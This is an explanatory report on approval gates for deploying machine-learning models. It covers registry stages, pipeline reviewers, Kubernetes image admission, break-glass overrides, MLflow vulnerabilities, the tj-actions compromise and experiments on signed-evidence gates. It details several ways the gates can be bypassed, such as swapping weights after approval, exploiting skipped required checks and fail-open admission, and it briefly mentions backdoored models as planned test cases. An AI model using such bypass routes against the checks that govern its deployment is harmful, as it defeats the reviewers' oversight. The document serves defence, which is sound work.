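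The account's credentials then become the most valuable thing to steal. GitHub can store them as *environment secrets*, which a job cannot read until a reviewer approves it. Dana can write a job that promotes version 7, but the job receives no working credentials until Ravi approves the run. This protects the account only if the environment holds the sole copy. If someone has also saved them as a general project secret, a job that doesn't reference the production environment may be able to use them without approval.

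GitHub warns that jobs on a customer's own machines do not run in isolated containers, even when they use environments. It advises customers to treat environment secrets there as no safer than general project secrets. Another job on the same machine might be able to read these secrets.

Google uses a different arrangement on Borg, its internal system for running software. Every Borg job runs under a service identity, and only the employees responsible for a service may deploy jobs under its identity. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes practice as of May 2024, explains that Borg normally issues a job's credentials only after checking that the job's code and configuration meet the service's policy. So even an employee with deployment rights cannot give unreviewed code access to users' data, except through an approved exemption or the emergency procedure.

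### Refusing to run an unapproved image

The servers make the last check before software runs. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many machines. Kubernetes starts each program from a *container image*, a package of the program and the files it needs, and groups running containers into *pods*.

In Kubernetes, a request to create a pod goes to a central program called the API server, which authenticates the sender and checks that the sender is authorized to make the request. *Admission controllers* then inspect the request's content, and any one of them can reject it. Kubernetes includes an admission controller called ImagePolicyWebhook, which queries an outside service to check whether each image may run. As of version 1.36, it is off by default. Its sample configuration fails open, permitting images when the outside service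 fails, and reuses each approval for 50 seconds.

Google Cloud's Binary Authorization is a more complete check that works with Google's Kubernetes service and several other platforms. Google Cloud describes a series of stages, such as testing, internal use, release to a fraction of customers and full production, each with its own servers and rules. When an image completes a stage, an authorised signer issues an attestation containing the image's location and digest. The servers for the next stage can refuse any image without that attestation. If the customer's policy requires an attestation for each stage, this design can prevent images from skipping stages, which SageMaker's sample policies do not do.

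Binary Authorization can still let through images that have not passed its check. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* describes "fail open" events, in which Kubernetes deploys an image even though the checking service is unavailable or too slow. A trial setting called dry run also allows images that violate the policy. Binary Authorization writes a log entry in both cases. A related feature periodically checks running images, but it logs violations without stopping the programs.

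### Weights that arrive after the check

An image check covers the model's weights only if they are in the image. In the bank's pipeline, the server downloads version 7 after it starts. Admission controllers don't inspect the download because it is a file transfer, not a request to create or change a pod. An approved server program could therefore load weights that nobody has reviewed.

Kubernetes can deliver model weights through an *image volume*, a newer feature that attaches files from an image registry to a container. Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* lists the feature as stable and on by default in version 1.36. Its design document, *KEP-4639*, includes loading language model weights alongside a model server as one use. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, adds in *How OCI artifacts will drive future AI use cases* (2025) that existing tools can sign and verify files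 packaged this way.

But ImagePolicyWebhook examines only images that run as containers and, according to Kubernetes, does not cover image volumes. If a company signed its weights and delivered them as an image volume, this controller would not check the signature. The company would need to write another admission rule for the volumes.

The bank can also build the weights into the server's image, so that any change to them changes the image's digest. But images for big models become very large, and each version needs a new one. Or the bank can put the approved digest of version 7 inside the image and have the server program refuse weights that don't match. Binary Authorization then protects the digest and the code that checks it. With either option, restricting access to stored weights by role and privilege, as RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends, reduces the number of people who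 could swap them.

### Version 7 at all three points

Suppose the bank adds the conditions on current stage and approval status to its registry. In GitHub, it bans self-review and stops administrators from bypassing the rules. It runs the scoring server on Google's Kubernetes service with Binary Authorization enforcing its policy.

Dana registers version 7, the specialist approves it in QA, and Ravi marks it approved for production. A deployment job then waits in GitHub until Ravi approves the job too. Once he does, the job receives the service account's credentials and submits the server's image. The image has the required attestation, so the server starts and downloads version 7.

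Ravi has now approved a model version in the registry and a job run in GitHub. The products don't connect the two approvals, so the job has to check that the version it is about to install is the one Ravi approved. The table shows how this setup handles the five ways to bypass the gate.

| Way round the gate | Registry | Pipeline | Serving point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the stage label | Blocks people without permission, but not someone with stolen service account credentials | Withholds the credentials from unapproved jobs, but cannot stop a direct edit | No block if the server downloads whichever version has the label |
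| Swapping the file in storage | No block | No block | Blocks if the weights are in the image, or if the server checks their digest |
| Changing the configuration or system prompt | No block | Blocks only if the change has to go through a deployment job | Blocks if the file is in the image |
| Using staging scores for real decisions | No block | No block | No block |
| Applying an approval to a later version | Blocks, because version 8 has its own stage and status | Blocks only if the job installs an exact version | Blocks if the weights are in the image, or if the server checks their digest |

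A check based only on an image's digest will not detect changes to configuration stored outside the image. If the bank sets the loan cut-off in the instructions that create the pod, for example, changing the cut-off leaves the digest the same and the check still passes. On Borg, Google's default policy requires review of both the code and the settings that staff supply at deployment. Google exempts some iterative machine learning development, where it finds human code review before deployment a poor fit. It says that other controls compensate, but does not describe them.

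### Rollback and emergency overrides

If version 7 starts refusing good applicants, the bank will want to restore version 6 quickly. Someone can do this by moving the alias back in MLflow or resetting the default version in Snowflake. With SageMaker's project templates, changing version 7 from Approved to Rejected makes the pipeline deploy the latest version that is still Approved. This method is fast, but it depends on careful record-keeping. If somebody marked version 6 as Rejected when it was retired, the pipeline may install version 5. If the bank withdrew version 6 because of a fault but forgot to change its status, the pipeline will redeploy the faulty model.

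A rollback job in GitHub waits for a reviewer like any other deployment. If self-review is banned, the engineer who starts the rollback needs a colleague to approve it, even in the middle of the night. Binary Authorization will accept version 6's old image if its attestation still satisfies the policy. That makes rollback easy, but to block the image permanently, the bank has to change the policy or remove the attestation.

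Emergency overrides differ mainly in who can use them and who learns that they were used. By default, a GitHub administrator can force a waiting deployment to proceed. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* tells the administrator to enter a reason, and the bypass works only while the job is pending. An organisation can disable the bypass, but it then needs another plan for emergencies when no reviewer is available.

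In Google's Kubernetes service, the override is a "break-glass" label in the request to create a pod. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes no second approval, so apparently anyone who can create pods can use the label unless the customer adds a rule against it. That rule also has to cover an older form of the label, which Google still accepts but no longer recommends. The service logs every use, even when the image would have passed the check, but the customer has to read the log or set up an alert. Google's security monitoring product classifies these deployments as possible attacks, under the heading *Defense Evasion*.

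Google's stricter internal procedure on Borg requires a developer who uses the emergency flag to submit a justification. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. A check that runs at least once a day then looks for jobs that don't meet current policy, including those started under the emergency procedure, and notifies their owners. Google does not report how often its developers use the flag, or how long unreviewed code stays in production.

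## Published flaws and unsafe defaults in registries and pipeline tools

Documentation describes what a product's checks should do, but a programming error can leave a check out. Customers usually learn of such errors from public vulnerability records. The main list, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), is run by the US non-profit MITRE and gives each reported flaw a number. A record describes the flaw and usually lists the affected versions and a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 to 8.9 is high and 9 or above is critical. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, often adds whether attackers are known to be using the flaw or there is only a *proof of concept*, a public demonstration that it works.

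### Five flaws in MLflow

Several of these records from 2026 concern MLflow, the open-source registry. MLflow checks permissions only after an operator turns on its built-in login system, basic-auth, and the flaws below left gaps in those checks.

CVE-2026-2651 matters most for a stage gate. MLflow can receive a large file in several parts, but the routes for these uploads didn't check whether the user had permission for those files. According to MITRE's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), one user could overwrite another's artefacts. At the bank, a trainee with an account for the marketing models could have replaced the weights of version 7.

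Two more flaws arose because MLflow uses two web frameworks, the libraries that receive requests and pass them to the right function. MITRE's *Authentication Bypass in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-2652, attributes the first flaw to a mismatch between the login checks in the older framework, Flask, and the newer one, FastAPI. The FastAPI check required a login only for addresses under "/gateway/". Anyone who could reach the server could therefore use certain other routes without logging in to submit or cancel jobs, read their results and insert false traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI application did. MITRE's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-0545, covers the job routes separately. It states that someone could run code on the server without logging in if the operator had enabled job execution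 and allowed jobs that run system commands or change files.

The last two flaws exposed information to any logged-in user. OSV's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026), an entry in an open database of flaws in open-source software, describes how users could list every version of every registered model, including its tags and storage address. MITRE's *Improper Access Control in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) covers CVE-2026-3198, which affected MLflow's gateway for managing connections to language models. Users could list the gateway's secrets, including API keys, the passwords that programs use. Someone with such a key might be able to call a model directly and bypass any check in the gateway.

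It can be hard to tell which version is safe because advisories disagree. For CVE-2026-2651, MITRE's description lists 3.10.1.dev0, a development build, as affected, but gives the earlier-numbered 3.10.0 as the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) lists 3.10.1 as still affected, and *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) from the code-hosting company GitLab lists a trial build of 3.11.0 as the first safe version. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) also gives later fixes than MITRE, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-3198* (2026) supplies a missing one. The bank should follow the most cautious listing.

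| Record | Missing check | Severity | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2651 | Permission for the particular files uploaded | 9.0 | Before 3.10.0, or through 3.10.1, depending on the database | 3.10.0, or 3.11.0-rc.1 according to GitLab |
| CVE-2026-2652 | Login on job and trace routes | 8.6 | 3.9.0 and earlier | 3.10.0, or 3.11.0 according to GitLab |
| CVE-2026-0545 | Login on job routes | 9.1, or 8.1 according to Red Hat | All versions up to the latest when published in April | No MLflow version in the CVE record; the workaround is to disable job execution |
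| CVE-2026-2734 | Permission for each model in a search | 6.5 | 3.9.0 and earlier | 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-3198 | Permission to list the gateway's secrets and settings | 6.5 | 3.9.0 named in the description | 3.11.0-rc.0, according to GitLab |

### Checks attached one route at a time

These flaws arose because MLflow's developers attached permission checks to individual routes, which left any route without a check open. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mlflow package* describes a later example. Before handling a request, the server looks up the operation in a table to find the required permission check. The table had no entry for LogInputs, an operation that records the datasets used in a training run, so the server carried out the request without checking permissions. The server correctly refused users without permission when they tried to record a metric on the same run, because that operation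 had an entry.

A developer who adds an operation must therefore remember to add its check, sometimes in several places. The search operation in CVE-2026-2734 was missing from two tables for MLflow's standard interface and from a third for GraphQL, another way to query the server.

MITRE's *MLflow Experiment-scoped Label Schema CRUD API authorization* (2026) records a missing check in code that MLflow had not yet released. The reply on the project's issue page was that the authorisation handlers "will be added before the release". That is a fair answer for unfinished code, but it also shows that developers can write a feature before its check, and so can forget the check. This happened with LogInputs, which OSV's *CVE-2026-69146* (2026) lists as unprotected from version 3.13.0 until 3.15.0, after the project had already repaired similar omissions.

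A design with fail-safe defaults would refuse any operation that has no entry in the table, so the developer would probably notice a forgotten entry at the first test. Operations that should be public, such as showing the login page, would need an entry marking them as public. To work toward complete mediation, the project could also run an automatic test that lists every route in both frameworks and fails if any lacks a check.

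Even then, a route can check the wrong thing, and a test that only looks for missing checks won't catch the error. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69148* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in MLflow before 3.15.0. When a user created a model version from an existing training run, the server checked that the file path stayed inside the permitted directory, but not that the user was allowed to read that run. A user could therefore retrieve another person's files through their own model version.

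### Replacing a model after its approval

CVE-2026-2651 lets a user overwrite a model version's weights after the version has been approved, while the registry still shows the same stage and approval. The registry keeps a version's database record from changing, but the flaw lets a user change the file that the record points to. Stricter rules about who may edit the stage label don't prevent this, because the swap leaves the label unchanged.

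The digest check at the bank's server detects the swap no matter which flaw the attacker used to reach the file, even an unreported one.

The server has to compare the file's digest with the reference digest before it loads the model. Some model formats can run code as they load, and MITRE lists code execution among the possible results of CVE-2026-2651. If the check comes after loading, the attacker's code may already have run. The reference digest also has to be stored where the upload routes cannot write, because an attacker who replaces the weights can easily replace a digest saved in the same folder.

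When the server rejects the altered file, the bank may not be able to score applications, so it needs a clean copy in separate storage. A digest also doesn't keep the weights secret. OSV's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026) describes another unprotected MLflow route that let users download model artefacts without permission.

### False evidence and a default password

Other flaws let users change the evidence for approving a model without changing the model itself. A user could exploit the LogInputs gap to add false dataset records to someone else's training run, and Ravi might approve version 7 believing that Dana had trained it on data she never used. Tenable's *CVE-2025-15381* describes a gap in the routes for assessments, which are judgements attached to an application's traces. Users whom the administrator had explicitly given no permissions could still create assessments. If the bank promoted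 an application after enough favourable assessments, one of these users could supply them. Comparing digests of the weights wouldn't reveal either kind of tampering, so the evidence needs its own protection, such as a signature from the program that ran the test.

An operator can also turn on the login system and still get little protection. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes default credentials written into MLflow's login configuration file, which an attacker could use to run code as the administrator. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws from researchers, reported this one to MLflow in October 2025 and published it in February 2026. Its advisory, updated in October 2026, lists 3.16.1 as the fixed version. The operator could have avoided the problem by changing the password, but an installer that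 requires a new password before starting the server doesn't rely on the operator to remember.

### Required checks that never ran

A pipeline gate can also let a change through even when its code works as documented. On GitHub, developers propose changes through *pull requests*, and a company can require certain automated checks to succeed before anyone merges one into a protected branch. If the bank's pipeline installs whatever is on that branch, merging a change effectively moves it to production.

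GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job reports "Success" and doesn't block a merge, even if the job is a required check. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* adds that a "neutral" result also satisfies the requirement. This is convenient when a test is irrelevant to a change, such as a typo fix in the instructions, but it can also let a bad model through if the skipped test is the one that should have stopped it.

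Suppose the bank requires a fairness test that depends on an earlier job to prepare the test data. If the earlier job crashes, GitHub skips the fairness test and may allow a merge that it would have blocked if the test had run and failed. The bank can fix this by making the fairness test run regardless of the earlier job's result, and fail when its data are missing. It can also add the earlier job to the required checks.

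A *workflow* is a file that defines a group of jobs. If GitHub skips a whole workflow because of a filter on file names or branches, or an instruction in the commit message, its checks stay "pending" and block the merge. An engineer who has seen this could easily assume, wrongly, that a skipped job also blocks the merge.

CircleCI, whose pipeline service can send results to GitHub, once planned to report skipped jobs as successes. It announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it had dropped the plan and would send no result for skipped jobs, partly to prevent anyone from using a skipped job to bypass a required check.

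GitHub requires checks to pass on the latest commit, so a test result from Monday doesn't cover code that Dana changes on Tuesday. But anyone with write permission to a project can set the state of any status check in it, so Dana could mark the fairness test as passed without running it. The company can prevent this by requiring the result to come from a specific GitHub app.

### The tj-actions compromise

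Pipelines also run components that outsiders maintain. One, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a proposed change affects. More than 23,000 code repositories used it, according to *Vulnerability Alert* (2025) by the security vendor Kodem.

Projects can refer to a component by a *tag*, a version name that its maintainers can move, much like an alias in MLflow. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066* records that on 14 and 15 March 2025 an attacker moved a GitHub Action's tags for versions 1 to 45.0.7 to malicious code that exposed pipeline secrets in the job logs. A project using one of these tags could run the malicious code without any change to its own code. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists access keys, GitHub tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk, and gives 46.0.1 as the fixed version.

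A required reviewer would not necessarily have helped. If the bank used this component in its deployment job, Ravi's approval would release the service account's credentials to that job, and the malicious code could then expose them in the log. Anyone who read the log could use them to change a model's stage directly, without starting a job for Ravi to approve.

Referring to the component by its commit identifier, a digest of the code, prevents a moved tag from changing what runs. Someone then has to update the identifier by hand to get security fixes, and should review the new code first. Organisations whose secrets had leaked also had to replace them, since installing the fixed version doesn't revoke a stolen key. A credential that expires after one deployment would have left the attacker much less time to use it.

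### Flaws found and flaws used

Attackers used the tj-actions flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30066* includes CISA's assessment that exploitation was "active". CISA's notes list only a proof of concept for four of the five MLflow flaws in the table. The five MLflow records contain no report of anyone using a flaw to put an unapproved model into production.

Severity scores mostly reflect how easy an attack would be and how much harm it could do, rather than how likely it is. The upload flaw has a severity of 9.0, but its estimated chance of being exploited within 30 days was only 0.0038, or about 1 in 260, in June 2026. That estimate comes from EPSS, a statistical model that predicts exploitation, and appears in *CVE-2026-2651 (GCVE-0-2026-2651)* (2026), a record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Attackers do target MLflow, though. *CVE-2026-69148*, from Action1, a company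 that sells software for installing updates, reports confirmed exploitation of another flaw, CVE-2026-64849, through which a stranger could make the server fetch data from internal systems.

The scores are also partly a matter of judgement. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* rates the default-password flaw 7.3, while *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability*, a page from the security vendor Corgea, rates it 9.8.

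Counting records is even less reliable for comparing products. CVE-2026-0545 and CVE-2026-2652 both cover the unprotected job routes, and the record about unreleased code describes a flaw that no released version contained. Anyone can read MLflow's code, and all five records in the table came through huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in open-source AI software. Outsiders can't read a closed registry's code, and if the vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers may never hear of it. A short list of records for a closed product may therefore mean only that fewer people have looked for flaws.

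Many weak gates are missing from vulnerability databases. GitHub documents how it treats skipped jobs, so relying on that behaviour would be the bank's configuration mistake. The databases also don't record how many organisations run an affected version, turn on its login system or let strangers reach the server, so they can't be used to estimate how often these gates fail in practice.

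## Experiments on release gates that check signed evidence

Several flaws in MLflow let users swap a model after its approval or add false records to the evidence for approving it. Signed attestations address both problems. Researchers have designed many gates that check these attestations but have tested few of the gates. In the most thorough test, from October 2026, researchers tried nine manipulations on three gates. One manipulation got past all three, and the researchers then measured how often the underlying weakness occurs in public pipelines.

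### How a test result becomes an attestation

Suppose the bank's test program has just measured the accuracy of version 7. The result reaches the gate like this.

1. The test program computes the digest of the bundle.
2. It writes a statement in a standard layout, which in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines. (in-toto is an open-source project for recording the steps of software production.) The *subject* contains the bundle's digest. The *predicate type* is an address that identifies the kind of claim, and the *predicate* is the claim itself, such as "accuracy 0.91, required 0.88, passed".
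3. It signs the statement with its secret key and puts both in an *envelope*. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, a page of documentation from a company that sells software registries, shows the envelope's three parts: the encoded statement, a label for its format, and the signatures, each with the identifier of the key that made it.
4. The gate finds the test program's public key in its own list of trusted keys and verifies the signature. If it accepted any key that came with the envelope, anyone could sign.
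5. The gate computes the digest of the bundle it is about to release and compares it with the subject.
6. The gate compares the claim in the predicate with the bank's policy.

in-toto matches files purely by digest, so renaming version 8 to "version 7" achieves nothing. A subject can list several digests made with different algorithms, and a single match is enough. The bank should therefore accept only strong algorithms, because an attacker may be able to construct a second file with the same digest under an outdated one.

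The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification uses this layout for *provenance*, a record of how a file was built and from what. SLSA's *Build* recommends checking the signature and digest, and confirming that the build ran on a trusted service, from the expected source repository and with the expected settings. The checker should refuse a file if the provenance contains settings it doesn't recognise. At Build Level 2, these checks detect tampering that happens after the build. Level 3 also requires the build service to protect the build and the signing key from outside attackers, though not from a malicious insider at the service.

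SLSA's build checks are designed for an attacker who can start a build and publish the result but cannot change the source code. They don't cover Dana, whose job is to change it. Provenance would show Ravi that version 7 came from the bank's own repository, but he would still have to judge her changes.

### Signing a whole model

Sigstore, another open-source project, allows signing without a permanent secret key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training job proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate also go into a transparency log, which others can monitor for signatures the company didn't intend. Anyone can verify the signature, even after the certificate expires. An attacker has no long-lived key to steal, but malicious code running inside the training job could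 probably still obtain a signature in the job's name.

A large model can consist of many files, and if each were signed separately, someone could combine files from different versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that uses a single signature over a list of every file's digest. The list can include datasets, configuration files such as the one with the bank's loan cut-off, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model reads.

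Signatures still have to be verified where the model is used. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), the chip company NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue, but enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual task. Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, an open-source system that serves models on Kubernetes, and the project is still reviewing it. The check would add little delay if it computed the file's digest during the download. That method added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, whereas reading the file a second time afterwards added up to 53 per cent. The check would still leave a gap when the server program restarts but its pod does not, because the download step doesn't run again and the server reloads its stored copy unchecked.

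The signature may also belong to a different file from the one in use. People often run a *quantised* copy of a language model, with weights rounded to a few bits each to save memory. The rounded file has a new digest, so the original signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly from the full-precision weights, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment used for the rounding.

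For four repositories, however, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details: a compiler setting and the exact recipe for rounding each part of the model. They could then recreate seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. A signature from whoever did the rounding would identify that person or company, but it wouldn't show that the file came from the approved weights. If the bank quantises its models, it should do so before testing, so that Ravi approves the file the server will load.

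### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't make a statement true. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that it also doesn't show the statement includes every relevant fact. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) argues that build provenance or a signed list of components should not automatically count as proof that a system meets its requirements, has been approved by someone with authority, or is safe. The bank's gate therefore needs rules for which signers to trust on which claims, and which claims are enough for a release.

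Many designs write these decisions as *policy as code*, meaning rules that a program can evaluate. A common choice is Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine. The pipeline sends it structured data, such as the signed statements for version 7, and the engine returns a decision. The pipeline has to enforce that decision, so a refusal has no effect if the pipeline ignores it.

Such rules work well when the engine only has to compare fields, such as checking whether the approver's name is on the list of reviewers. Kainan and Hershman, who work for JFrog, note that this kind of check can't determine whether a code change meets a requirement written in prose. Someone first has to turn the requirement into numbers. If the bank's policy forbids "unfair differences between age groups", an engineer might write that approval rates must lie within five percentage points of each other. The choice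 of five is an important decision, though it looks like a technical detail. Nirujan and colleagues found that different people interpret the same principle differently, and that coded rules go out of date when regulations, models or data change.

### A gate that can quarantine

Yes-or-no gates are awkward when evidence is missing for innocent reasons, which is common with models from outside the organization. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that can allow, quarantine or block language models and their components. It would check them before they enter any trusted environment, including those for training, fine-tuning and deployment.

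The gate receives two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment and settings that produced the model. Release claims cover the model file's digest and format, any code embedded in it, security scan results, and the permissions the model needs once deployed. The gate checks the format, verifies whatever signatures and provenance exist, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use reports from tools that monitor what a file does when it runs.

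If a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code as it loads, the gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by converting the model to a safer format. If the model then tries to contact an unknown server when the organisation loads it in an isolated environment, the gate blocks it. Quarantine is still fail-closed as long as nobody can use the model in the meantime, but staff under pressure may ask for exceptions, which Tan and colleagues plan to count.

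Tan and colleagues have not yet reported any results. Their short paper describes a design and a plan to test it on malicious packages, malicious models from public hubs, and models with *backdoors*, which behave normally until a particular input triggers them. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that set off at least one of the gate's rules. This could overstate how well the gate works, because a rule may fire on one step without the gate stopping the attack. However, they also plan to record the gate's final decision in each scenario and false alarms on clean models. They accept that scanning cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

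### When an old result still counts

The bank's gate ties each attestation to the digest of the whole bundle. If Dana corrects a comment in the code, the digest changes and every test has to run again. This is safe but takes a lot of time and compute, so many teams reuse earlier results for the parts that haven't changed. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) worked out when reuse is safe, built a gate to enforce those conditions, and tested it.

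In their design, the policy contains a *contract* for each check, which lists the check's *dependencies* (the files and settings that can affect its result), the maximum age of a result, and the keys that may sign it. A signed result is valid for a proposed release only if it meets six conditions:

1. The signature verifies under a key that the contract authorises for this check.
2. The result names the check's current contract, by digest.
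3. The result names the same deployment context, meaning the intended use, setting and risk tier.
4. The result lists exactly the dependencies in the contract, and the digest of each one matches the proposed release.
5. The result is no older than the maximum age.
6. The result is a pass.

The gate releases a version only if the version references the current policy and has a valid result for every check the policy requires at that version's risk tier.

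A separate program, the *planner*, decides which checks to run again after a change. The gate works out the required checks from the policy and examines each result itself, without reading the planner's output. Suppose a bug makes the planner skip the fairness test after Dana changes the training data. The stored fairness result still contains the old data's digest, so it fails condition 4 and the gate holds the release. A planner error can waste work or delay a release, but it cannot cause the release of a version that lacks a valid result. Leaving the planner out of the release decision also keeps the trusted part of the system small, as Anderson recommended in 1972.

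Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that reusing valid results leads to the same decision as rerunning every check, under four assumptions. Each contract must list everything that can affect the check, every listed item must have a digest or an agreed comparison method, the check must reach the same decision whenever its inputs are the same, and the gate must apply the rules correctly.

### Nine manipulations and three gates

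The experiment compared this gate with two simpler ones. The planner-trusting gate releases a version when every check the planner scheduled has passed, like a pipeline that deploys once all its jobs succeed. The signature-only gate confirms that each required check has a signed pass and that the version names the current policy. It doesn't verify whether the signer had authority over that check, or which files and deployment the result describes.

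| Manipulation or fault | Planner-trusting gate | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a check, and an old result for different data takes its place | Released | Released | Held |
| Somebody reuses a result from another deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Somebody edits a failing result to "pass" after signing | Released | Held | Held |
| The model team signs its own test result | Released | Released | Held |
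| The result is too old | Held | Released | Held |
| The policy changed after the checks ran | Released | Held | Held |
| Somebody submits a high-risk system as low-risk | Released | Released | Held |
| A required check never ran | Released | Held | Held |
| A file changed that affects a check but is missing from its contract | Released | Released | Released |
| **Total held** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

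All three gates also released two legitimate versions and held one that had genuinely failed a test, so the full gate did not score well just by refusing everything.

The planner-trusting gate's only success was partly luck. The planner noticed that a result had expired and reran the check, which then happened to fail. The signature-only gate caught the edited result because editing breaks the signature, but it accepted a genuine signature from the wrong team. If Dana's team has a valid key for another purpose, this gate would let the team certify its own model. Signing evidence therefore provides only a small part of the protection. Most of the improvement from three to eight comes from checking who signed and exactly what the result describes.

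The full gate requires risk classification as a separate check to guard against a false risk tier. The signed classification includes a digest of the deployment context, so a version that claims a lower tier does not match the signed classification.

The manipulation that passed every gate changed the definition of the groups that the fairness test compares. At the bank, that might mean changing the youngest age group from "under 25" to "under 30". The contract for the fairness test did not list the file containing this definition, so the gate never compared that file's digest. The stored result still met all six conditions, although it came from a test that used the old groups. No gate can detect this from the contract alone, because the mistake is in the contract.

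The score of 8 out of 9 shows which kinds of manipulation the gate can stop, but it doesn't measure what share of real attacks the gate would stop, because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla designed both the gate and the scenarios, each of which tests a single piece of the gate's logic. They also assume that nobody has stolen an authorised key, that authorised test programs report honestly, and that the gate's code and policy are protected. The prototype was not connected to a model registry or deployment system, where flaws like MLflow's could undermine those assumptions. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the gate usually verified nine results in less than half a millisecond on a laptop.

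### Undeclared dependencies in 714 public pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then measured how often declarations are incomplete in projects that use DVC (Data Version Control), an open-source tool for machine learning pipelines. A DVC pipeline file lists the command, inputs and outputs of each step. (DVC calls these steps "stages", but they are not lifecycle stages.) DVC reruns a step only if the step's definition or one of its listed inputs has changed. If a training script uses a separate data-cleaning module that nobody listed as an input, DVC won't retrain the model when someone edits that module.

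From 3,524 candidate projects, the study selected 714 with usable histories, containing 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes). It treated each step as a check and the step's output as the evidence. For each commit, it worked out which steps DVC would rerun. It then traced the code each step imports and the configuration files it names to find steps that DVC would skip even though code or configuration they use had changed. It did not count edits to comments and formatting as changes.

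DVC's rule avoided 83.4 per cent of step executions, which is why teams like it. But in 3.3 per cent of commits, it reused at least one stale result, meaning one whose code or configuration had changed. This happened at least once in 31 per cent of pipelines. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla ran their own gate on these histories, it released all 1,237 commits in which they had found a stale result, as their theory predicted.

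They compared DVC's rule with several alternatives:

| What triggers a new run | Steps executed | Commits with a stale result | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every commit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared inputs only (DVC's rule) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared inputs, imported code and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
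| Declared inputs, with everything run again after any undeclared change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A program can find imported code automatically. Adding this code to the declarations cut stale results from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent of commits and added only 1.8 percentage points of work. The usual fail-closed approach, which reruns everything whenever an undeclared file changes, did no better and executed about three times as many steps. Most of the undeclared changes that triggered reruns were presumably irrelevant to most of the steps.

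The figure of 0.4 per cent leaves out the software environment, such as library versions. A library update might change a test result, and reading the code cannot show whether it does. With these updates included, results were possibly stale in 10.5 per cent of commits, even when imported code was counted as an input. To be safe, a bank would have to treat environment files as inputs too and run 26.2 per cent of steps.

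Evaluation results that DVC reused were stale 4.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for training and 2.0 per cent for data preparation. This is a problem for release gates because they rely on evaluation results as evidence.

### Did the stale results matter?

A change in the code doesn't always change the result. To see how often it might, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined a random sample of 40 flagged events by hand. The undeclared dependency was real in 36 of them, and in 14 of those the change plausibly altered the output. In one case, the system prompt for language-model agents had been rewritten, and the pipeline would have reused benchmark scores from the old prompt. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as an added function that nothing used yet. The analysis program had flagged the remaining four events by mistake.

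If 14 in 40 is typical, about 1.2 per cent of all commits reused a result that was plausibly wrong. With such a small sample, the true share could easily be between about 0.7 and 1.7 per cent.

One case involved the pipeline that produces initial home values for Cook County, Illinois, which the county Assessor's Office publishes. Until August 2024, the pipeline's DVC file did not list the scripts that each step runs. In January 2024, a developer changed one line in the evaluation script so that it raised estimated home values below 1 to 1, instead of capping values at 1. The script uses these values to calculate how uniform and fair the assessments are. Because the DVC file did not list the script, DVC would have kept the old statistics, and a gate that checked only declared inputs would have accepted them.

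The analysis found stale results in 83 (31 per cent) of the 264 commits before the office listed its scripts, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla count this as independent support for their method, because the maintainers chose the repair that the analysis recommends. The drop to zero is weaker evidence, since the analysis flags missing declarations and the office had just added them. The replay also cannot show whether the office ever relied on a stale statistic, because staff could have rerun the evaluation by hand.

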